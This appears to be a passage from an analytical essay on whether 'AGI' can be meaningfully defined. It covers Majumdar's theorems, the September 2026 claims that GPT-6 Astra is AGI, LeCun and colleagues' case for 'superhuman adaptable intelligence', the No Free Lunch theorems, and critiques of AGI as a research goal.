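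Majumdar then argues that AGI is fragile because a small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify an agent. Suppose the rules allow an agent to fail 5% of the time, and its only weakness is one obscure puzzle that never comes up. If the examiners devote 6% of the exam to that puzzle, the agent no longer qualifies. The arithmetic is right, but the change has to be bigger than the permitted failure rate. Majumdar includes that restriction in the theorem but then describes it as covering "arbitrarily small" changes, which is true only if the agent already fails as often as the rules allow.

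His theorem against universal robustness has a plainer error. Under the theorem, an agent fails the robustness condition if some permitted alteration harms its performance on any share of tasks, however small. But if an alteration harms performance on 1% of tasks and the condition allows 5%, the agent passes. The proof works only when the condition allows no harm on any share of tasks.

Majumdar also applies an established inequality from learning theory. If an agent practises on n tasks drawn at random, its practice score differs on average from its expected score on fresh tasks of the same kind by at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the trained agent carries about the practice tasks. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the average gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inequality limits how misleading practice scores can be, and the limit tightens as the number of tasks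 grows. He presents it as a limit on how far skills can transfer, but it has no bearing on whether the agent could handle tasks of a different kind.

One theorem is that no computer program can reliably certify AGI. It rests on a 1953 result by Henry Gordon Rice. He proved that when some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

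No program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. For any computation, one can build an agent that runs the computation to the end and only then starts behaving like an AGI. This agent is an AGI if and only if the computation finishes. A perfect AGI checker could therefore determine whether any given computation will finish, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

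But Rice's theorem need not apply here, because the argument assumes agents that can run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If an agent must answer within a million steps, an examiner can run it for that long and check the answer. With a finite set of tasks, the examiner could in principle test every one, even if it took longer than the age of the universe.

Where it does apply, it rules out a checker that works for every program, but not a proof about one program. No checker can determine for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet computer scientists have proved that many particular sorting programs do. Majumdar concludes that an AI cannot improve itself by certifying that each successor is an AGI. That may be so, but the AI could still test its successors and keep the better ones, much as engineers do now.

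The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is undefined, because nobody can prove a property undecidable without defining it first. Majumdar's nine conditions define AGI, though they leave the tasks unspecified.

### The announcements of September 2026

The two executives who announced AGI in September 2026 did not define the term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Greg Brockman praised Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with a test that someone could run, and agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. He offered no such test to support his view that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely ill-defined term shortly before the launch.

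On September 6 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used in AI, posted "AGI has arrived." TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already declared this once that year, based on the popularity of AI agents. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

The AGI Society, which represents the research community that popularised the term, responded on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. The Society therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. A table lists what each test evaluates and any results for Astra.

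Astra had no results on some of the best-known tests. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and in the Lovelace Test it has to create something its designers cannot explain. For both, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Its survey of older proposals also includes the Coffee Test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Nils Nilsson's test of whether machines can do people's paid jobs. It adds benchmarks for video games, robots, scientific discovery and driving. The Society found that Astra's results were evidence of several proposed components of general intelligence, and that nobody had directly evaluated the model on others.

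Astra's scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. OpenAI published no Astra result for GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). The omission is notable because GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of the AGI definition in its charter.

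The Society raised a further question about what counts as one system. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then translated it into a computer-checkable form. This is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have done it alone. A definition of AGI has to specify whether a company's whole collection of models counts, as well as whether the harness does.

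Marcus judges such claims against a list of tasks. In late 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. Their ten tasks include following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and picking up almost any new video game within hours. The list also includes writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, building bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description, and translating any published mathematical proof into a computer-checkable form. The other three tasks are to produce books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. According to the Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI.

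On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The Navier–Stokes work soon complicated that claim. Astra's part in it was an impressive translation of a proof, though the task requires the ability to translate any proof in the literature. The proof itself is arguably a discovery of the calibre intended.

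In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a definition of AGI and then turned to a list of tasks that in places describes superintelligence. The complaint is partly right. Anyone who succeeds at eight of the ten tasks must succeed at at least one of the three prize-winning ones, which is far more than we expect of a well-educated adult. But Marcus and Brundage fixed their list well over a year before Astra existed, so he did not devise it to exclude Astra. The problem is that he has endorsed two standards, and a system could meet one without meeting the other.

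Investors were apparently unmoved by Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. Economists told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that if AI were about to set off explosive growth, real interest rates should rise in anticipation. One reason is that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. This tests what AGI would do to the economy, but a machine could match an educated adult in every respect while firms took years to make use of it.

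Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a republished column, argued that disagreement over whether AGI had arrived showed that it had not, because a real arrival would have ended the argument. But people with different definitions of AGI would still disagree even if they agreed on every fact about Astra. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that there is no single test for AGI and probably never will be.

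### What a vague term can still do

Defenders of the term can accept nearly all of this objection. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares pursuing AGI to driving to the Bay Area. People disagree about exactly where the Bay Area begins, but a driver leaving New York knows to head west and doesn't need a street address yet.

This is a good answer to the objection that a goal is useless without a sharp boundary, and for years it fitted the facts. GPT-5 was closer to AGI than GPT-4 on almost any definition. The answer is less help in judging announcements of arrival, such as Brockman's and Huang's, because knowing which way to drive doesn't tell you whether you have arrived. The comparison also assumes that everyone is going to roughly the same place. If more chips and text keep raising profits and exam scores but do little for learning from a few examples, then Chollet and Bach have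 a different destination in mind. Critics of AGI as a research goal call the apparent agreement an "illusion of consensus".

Another reply is that many useful scientific terms began vague. People spoke of hot and cold long before anyone had a thermometer, and biologists worked with genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. Scientists could not have done the work that made these concepts exact if they had insisted on exact concepts first. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one built for a purpose, and Aguilera Briones treats AGI as a candidate for it.

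A vague term can become precise, as "temperature" did, but AGI may not, since other vague terms, such as "vital force", were never sharpened and scientists dropped them. Temperature became precise partly because different kinds of thermometer largely agreed with one another, and the measures of AGI so far do not. Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence about what AI can do will by itself make them agree. Calling something intelligent is partly a value judgement, like calling something art, and companies stand to gain or lose money depending on where the line is drawn.

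Many purposes don't require a precise definition of AGI. An employer can test a model on the job itself, and a government worried about cyberattacks can measure how well a model carries them out. Research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems also continues without the label, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges. The lack of a definition causes problems when people attach consequences to the term itself, as OpenAI and Microsoft did until April 2026.

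## The objection that human intelligence is not general

Some critics would still object to the term AGI if it were defined exactly, because they think the word "general" is wrong even as a description of people. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Yann LeCun called the name "kind of a misnomer", saying that human intelligence is quite specialised. In February 2026 he and three co-authors made the full argument in the paper proposing Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI).

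Goldfeder and colleagues defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for SAI instead, which in their view favours world models and self-supervised learning (learning from the structure of unlabelled data).

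A supporter of AGI could accept much of this list. The claim about people is the one that threatens the whole idea.

### People as specialists

People who call human intelligence general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Others mean that people can learn almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen has adapted to chess about as far as a person can, yet programmers can now build a far stronger player without much difficulty. The researchers conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution equipped us for walking and seeing, which feel easy but are hard to program, and did little to equip us for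 chess.

This shows that human ability has a ceiling, but not that it is narrow. A decathlete is still an all-rounder even though a specialist sprinter would win the 100 metres.

Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for a useful goal. It must be feasible, at least in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition of general intelligence has to describe something general. And it must be assessable, with a clear measure of progress. They find that none of the best-known definitions of AGI meets all three.

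| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task that people can do | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks and seems to leave out physical ones |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Not consistent | He calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" |
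| Levels of AGI: a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | Finite resources could not produce such performance |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | The range includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not consistent, not assessable | It covers only some tasks, and the list of tasks keeps growing |

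If "general" means "universal", it is hard to see how any definition of AGI could succeed, because one that covers every computable task is infeasible to meet and one that covers less is not truly general. But "general" doesn't normally mean "universal". A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses but need not treat all of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect some readers to object that this is only a dispute about a word. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that human intelligence is general has encouraged researchers to pursue the narrow goal of imitating people. Their worry is reasonable, but a company founded to pursue AGI built AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures far better than any person could unaided.

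### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

The paper's main mathematical support is the No Free Lunch theorem, which it summarises as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. There are several such theorems. The one about learning, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s, concerns an algorithm that sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to predict the rest. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and two possible labels. Averaged over every possible labelling with equal weight, every algorithm's expected error is exactly one half on the inputs it has not seen.

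For example, suppose red, blue and white berries may each be safe or poisonous, which makes eight possibilities. An algorithm learns whether the red and blue berries are safe and must predict whether the white ones are. One algorithm, Copy, predicts that white will be like blue, and another, Flip, predicts the opposite.

| Red | Blue | White | Copy | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
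| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each is right four times out of eight, and no rule can do better. Whatever the algorithm learns about red and blue, two possibilities remain for white, and any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other.

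Specialists do no better than generalists on this average. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the theorem with a general-purpose classifier and some others, which all have the same average performance. So the theorem alone gives no reason to prefer a specialist.

The tie depends on weighting every labelling equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, even if a thousand kinds of berry have turned out to be safe, the chance that the next kind is safe is still 50%. They defend a weaker result that doesn't need the assumption. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This result rules out a universal learner, and to that extent Goldfeder and colleagues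 are right.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems are not an argument for giving all problems equal weight. But he warns that showing the real world to be non-uniform is not enough to determine which algorithm to use. An algorithm performs well if it suits the problems it is used on.

### Broad without being universal

A broad learner is therefore possible if real problems have enough in common for one algorithm to suit many of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that they do in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure structure by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, the same quantity Legg and Hutter use to weight environments. Almost all possible data is patternless, and at most one string of bits in about 524,000 can be described in a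 way that saves 20 bits or more. Real datasets usually compress by far more than 20 bits.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, rearranged the numbers as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned to predict the labels, although neighbouring "pixels" had no spatial relationship. GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to number sequences with simple rules, and this tendency was stronger in its larger versions. Even language models with random, untrained parameters showed some bias towards simplicity. These results show that a learner can be useful well outside the field it was designed for, even if it isn't the best tool there.

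In 2017, Chollet used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that year, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, that some predictors are clearly more general than others. For example, a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so 150 heads and 75 tails yield about 67%. It takes a while to match the fixed rule on the 73% coin, but it can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also spot a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would learn only that a third of the flips are heads.

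None of these predictors is universal, but Laplace's rule works in more situations than the fixed rule, and a person can handle more than either. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison between people and octopuses. People can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon is similar enough to the Earth that their ways of learning still work there.

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument against universal ability is that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero. This is true if every task gets an equal share, but a system could spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the third, and so on. Every task would get some energy, though most would get far too little to be useful. Legg and Hutter's measure is also unequal, giving most weight to simple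 environments, which is why they say in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to it. A finite agent could score well on their measure without mastering every environment.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns. But he called brains "extremely general" because he considers both brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Hassabis said that an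 approximate Turing machine could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines, and that it would not matter much if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". A simple calculation supports the claim about human limits. Thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible combinations of answers. If a rule assigned an arbitrary verdict to each combination, reciting the verdicts at one a second would take 34 years. Nobody could learn most rules of this kind, but most are also patternless, so nobody would want to. The problems people can handle may still include nearly every task they care about.

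Hassabis's distinction between general and universal is sound, but his appeal to Turing machines is weaker. A home computer from the 1980s is also a Turing machine in this approximate sense, and it learns nothing until somebody programs it to. No single program can learn every computable pattern from examples, either. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, one can build a sequence by always writing the digit it did not predict. The sequence is computable because the program is, yet the program gets every digit wrong, however much time and memory it has. A second program that simulates the first can predict the sequence perfectly.

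Hassabis's best evidence is what people have done. LeCun said that we "suck" at chess because we lack the memory and speed to search the possible moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues think that people adapt well only within the range of tasks that evolution made important, but that range is very wide if it includes designing airliners.

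Hassabis and LeCun disagree more about the word "general" than about current AI. A month later, at Davos, Hassabis said that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun said that language models would not lead to it, according to Fortune (2026).

### Do specialists win?

Even if human intelligence is general, specialised AI might still be better to build. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists outperform generalists wherever resources are limited. A species that evolves to suit one habitat often does worse in others. In machine learning, training a model on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes the model worse at another. They conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein structures and folding laundry should be done by separate AI systems.

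AlphaFold is their main example of a successful specialist. Its developers tailored its design and training to a single scientific problem, and it set a new standard of accuracy on that problem. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a more recent specialist.

In mathematics, by contrast, a general model has outperformed earlier specialized systems. In 2024 two specialized DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, reached gold. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, also a general model, put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. These successes do not show that breadth alone was enough, because developers also train general models intensively on mathematics. A fairer test would compare a general model with one trained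 only for mathematics at the same total cost.

Training on other subjects is more likely to help a system with mathematics than with predicting storm tracks or protein structures. For storms and proteins, researchers have large, uniform records and a clear way to score each prediction. To do mathematics, a system has to read problems stated in words, draw on many fields and often write code.

When tasks have much in common, one generalist can learn them all with far less computing power than separate specialists would need. Suppose ten tasks share a core that takes 80 units of computing power to learn, and each task needs one further unit of its own. Ten specialists would need 810 units in total, while one generalist would need 90. A specialist that received all 90 units might still do slightly better at its one task. If the tasks shared nothing, the generalist would save no computing power,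 and negative transfer could make it worse than the specialists.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts internally. Some large models already send each input to only a few of their many sub-networks. But if that counts as specialisation, any success by a general model can be credited to specialisation. Such a model also gives users a single system that does many jobs, which is most of what supporters of AGI want. The paper also suggests combining separate specialists into a larger system, but this could also produce a generalist, such as a language model that calls AlphaFold when it needs a protein structure.

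The paper says its case for specialisation is compatible with Sutton's Bitter Lesson, because engineers' knowledge of a domain is different from a system's focus on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaGo Zero is an example, since it used no human games and played only Go.

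That answer is logically sound, but the history of the field only partly supports it. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks replaced methods designed by hand for particular kinds of data, and how one design, the transformer, now handles text, images and much else. Engineers can still train a separate transformer for each task, so a general design does not require a general system. Goldfeder and colleagues' recommendations are harder to reconcile with Sutton, who warned against building in our own ideas about how minds work. They want a hierarchy of varied modules, partly because the brain is "a system of systems", and they want engineers to design the coordination between specialists.

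### Is SAI any clearer?

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as an intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to tasks outside the human range "that have utility". Measuring it by speed of learning avoids the weakness that Chollet saw in tests of performance. LeCun has since made the same point with a line he attributes to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know" (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

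But the paper does not define "utility". It mentions economic value and societal agreement as candidates and says the choice hardly affects its argument, but the choice does affect the measurement. If one system learns chess in an hour and tax law in a month, while another takes a week to learn each, which one adapts faster depends on how much each skill counts. Majumdar raised the same problem for AGI.

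"Speed" also needs a unit, such as days or games played. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players after three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. The program therefore needed far less time than a person but far more games. Chollet's definition accounts for practice and starting knowledge, but the SAI measure, as stated, does not.

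Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes measuring adaptivity by something easier to count, the number of settings, such as the size of each training adjustment, that a person has to choose for the system. The ideal number is zero, which he says no existing system has achieved. However, a system could need no settings and still learn very slowly. Kriuk also requires competitive performance across "a diverse distribution of tasks", and somebody would have to choose those tasks.

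Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition partly because testers would face an ever-growing list of tasks. Testers would face the same list if they were checking whether a system can learn to beat people at any human task. They could instead test a representative sample, weighted by some agreed measure of importance, but OpenAI could do the same for its own definition.

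## The objection that one shared goal harms research

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with another shared goal, but Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors doubt that a field as broad as AI needs one. They presented *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

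### Six traps

People who use the same word can assume they share a goal, and so never discuss their differences. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "illusion of consensus" and contrast AGI with fairness, whose meaning researchers openly dispute. For example, if 50 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay but only 20 of 100 in another, a lender who approves exactly those who would repay will approve the two groups at different rates. Equalising the rates means refusing some applicants who would repay or accepting some who would not. Researchers know about this conflict, so they have to specify which kind of fairness they want, whereas people who announce progress towards AGI rarely have to specify what they mean by it.

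Vague concepts also "supercharge bad science" by letting researchers draw grand conclusions from modest results. One team took a model's ability to link objects in a picture to their wider context as evidence of "imagination", a human faculty that the experiment may not have measured. Vagueness also makes it harder to tell whether researchers were exploring for ideas or testing one fixed in advance. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons where there is no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Reporting only that comparison makes a chance result look like a confirmed prediction. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the co-authors, told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that people ask whether a new model works, when a scientist would also ask whether it works for the expected reasons.

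"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as if it were purely technical. The example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. Somebody had to decide that intelligence means earning reward and that simple environments should count most, even though the formula looks like pure mathematics. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors compare intelligence to health, because both words express approval as well as describe something. The comparison seems right, though Legg and Hutter at least published their weights, so critics can see what to dispute.

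In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merit. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while the AI industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Neural networks became successful in the 2010s partly because chips designed for video games happened to suit them. This history doesn't clearly count against pursuing AGI, a goal that itself survived the 1990s because a few people ignored the consensus.

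"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the extra work programmers face later when they take a shortcut. Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for. They may then test it on a "holistic" benchmark, which tends to be a bundle of unrelated tests that may not match anything users want. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the variety of a system's tasks and its ability to surprise people. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, complained to Hendrix that developers train models on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and then call the mixture "general" instead of examining what is in it.

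The sixth trap is "normalized exclusion", in which users, outside experts and researchers without large computing budgets have little say over goals. The paper's best-known case is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a problem that, according to the paper, continued more than eight years after people first noticed it. The case shows why it matters who designs and tests a system, but the software had a narrow purpose, and the pursuit of AGI did not cause the error. The paper's argument about money is stronger. Companies chasing AGI by scaling need hardware that even top universities cannot afford, which gives these companies an advantage in setting the field's agenda.

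### One goal or many

Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors recommend that researchers state their goals specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose those goals. Mitchell similarly told Hendrix that policymakers should ask what AI should be useful for and, for each use, what evidence would show that it works.

The second recommendation would mean spreading computing power more evenly. A supporter of scaling can object that splitting the budget for one huge model among a hundred projects produces a hundred small models and no large one. But a laboratory could diversify by giving only a tenth of its computing power to other approaches. If a model's error falls by 5% with every doubling of computing power, this would raise the error by less than 1%.

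The paper also considers an alternative, which is to keep AGI as the goal but define it better. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", for example, came with an open discussion of the disagreements behind earlier definitions. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors admit that they cannot rule out the possibility that such work avoids the traps. They still reject the alternative, for three reasons:

- People often want AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals.
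- "Intelligence" and "general" promise so much that even careful definitions will not prevent hype.
- Technology should serve people, and researchers chasing AGI often lose sight of them.

The conflict in the first reason is weaker than it appears, because one laboratory can pursue AGI while others pursue different goals. Problems begin only when AGI takes most of the money and talent. Later events better support the second reason. In March 2025 Mitchell predicted that organisations would declare AGI achieved, partly because so much money had already been spent on it. Brockman and Huang declared it achieved eighteen months later.

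The paper's fallback goal, supporting and benefiting human beings, is no more specific than AGI. OpenAI's mission already includes that promise, so the company could adopt the goal without changing anything, and a researcher couldn't use it to choose between working on tutoring and working on cancer. The paper argues that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs, but these work only once somebody has named the people and the need, such as halving the number of tumours that doctors miss. AGI also becomes testable once somebody names the tasks. "Benefit people" does have the advantage of making researchers ask whether an ability is worth having. A model that gets better at breaking into computers is closer to AGI on many definitions, but it has not obviously helped anyone.

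### Would the same problems arise without AGI?

Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science "exists independently of AGI", and that the vagueness of the term makes them much worse. The paper doesn't test this causal claim by comparing research aimed at AGI with other research. Blili-Hamelin doesn't dismiss all work on AGI, and said he was surprised by how thoughtful many accounts of it were.

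Critics have made much the same complaint about other names for the goal. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) called the "dominant vision" of autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields unproductive and dangerous. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, because the researchers behind the Dartmouth workshop needed a label that would tie together diverse problems and appeal to a funder. When President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objected that such terms distort public understanding and misdirect concern. Abandoning the word AGI would therefore probably change little if the same companies went on building the same systems. The objection is stronger when it concerns the shared goal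 rather than its name.

Companies pursuing AGI have also produced useful work, including GPT-3 and AlphaFold, though nobody can say whether other people would have built them without that goal. AlphaFold is close to what the critics recommend, because it had a specific problem, a clear test and obvious users. A company can evidently pursue AGI and still give its researchers specific goals.

### Has AI research become narrower?

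If a shared goal crowds out other work, research should have become less diverse. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) looked for such a decline in papers posted to a public archive up to August 2020. They measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. Diversity grew after 2012 but stalled from about 2017. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. Company researchers favoured deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods, ethics and health.

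More recently, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). For each year, they measured the distance between pairs of papers, from 0 for papers with the same mix of terms to 1 for papers with no terms in common. The average distance stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics but fell steadily in computer science. Health and life sciences also seemed to become less diverse, until the researchers removed 105 stock phrases on topics such as licensing and authors' contributions.

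Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend in computer science to a growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. The trend could arise without research within AI becoming narrower. If machine learning grew from 30% to 60% of computer science papers, the chance that two randomly chosen papers would both be about it would rise from 9% to 36%. The average paper would then look more like the others even if every subfield stayed as varied as before. Papers on different problems can also share terms because they use the same tools.

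AI research has become more concentrated on language models, but work on other topics continues. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. In every year up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, or about 19% of the total. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were also shifting priorities across computer science. But the five AI conferences accepted so many more papers than before that the 16,080 without the keyword in 2025 outnumbered all the papers from any earlier year. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five, older topics lost share but still produced many papers.

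None of these studies tests whether the pursuit of AGI caused the change, and the timing gives some reason for doubt. The decline in computer science was under way by 2015, while Belsunces Gonçalves dates AGI's arrival in the mainstream to 2018, when OpenAI published its charter. Papers on language models multiplied after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when researchers had a powerful new tool to study as well as the distant goal of AGI.

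Klinger and colleagues offer explanations that don't depend on AGI. Once a method becomes popular, more people learn it and build hardware and software for it, which makes it more attractive. Individual researchers also gain little from working on alternatives. Suppose a year's work on the standard method is worth 3 units to society, and the researcher receives 2 of them. A year on a neglected method has a 10% chance of being worth 100 units, of which the researcher would receive 5. The neglected method has a higher expected value for society (10 units rather than 3) but a lower one for the researcher (0.5 rather than 2). Every researcher may therefore sensibly choose the standard method, even though society would benefit if some of them didn't.

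This supports public funding for a variety of approaches, whatever the companies call their goal. AlphaGo shows how variety can help, since it combined neural networks with an older technique for searching through possible moves.

### The political critique

Some critics think the goal of AGI harms society as well as research. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call claims about AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract" and a way for technology executives to avoid accountability. They give the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued that AI's emissions should not worry us because AGI will solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a data-centre project announced at the White House, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 but the Senate later removed.

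These examples show how people use the idea of AGI in politics, but they show much less about motives, since an executive who says AGI will solve climate change may believe it. The argument about emissions is poor even if it is sincere, because the emissions are certain and the solution is not. Hanna and Bender don't measure any effect on research.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building AGI to seven ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents their 2024 argument that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century eugenics. According to the page, they relied on the writings of leading figures, investigative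 reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They accept that many people working on AGI don't share these views.

An idea's origins don't determine whether it is good. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists use without accepting his politics. The evidence about funding matters more, because wealthy believers can influence which questions researchers study, but it doesn't show what those researchers would otherwise have done.

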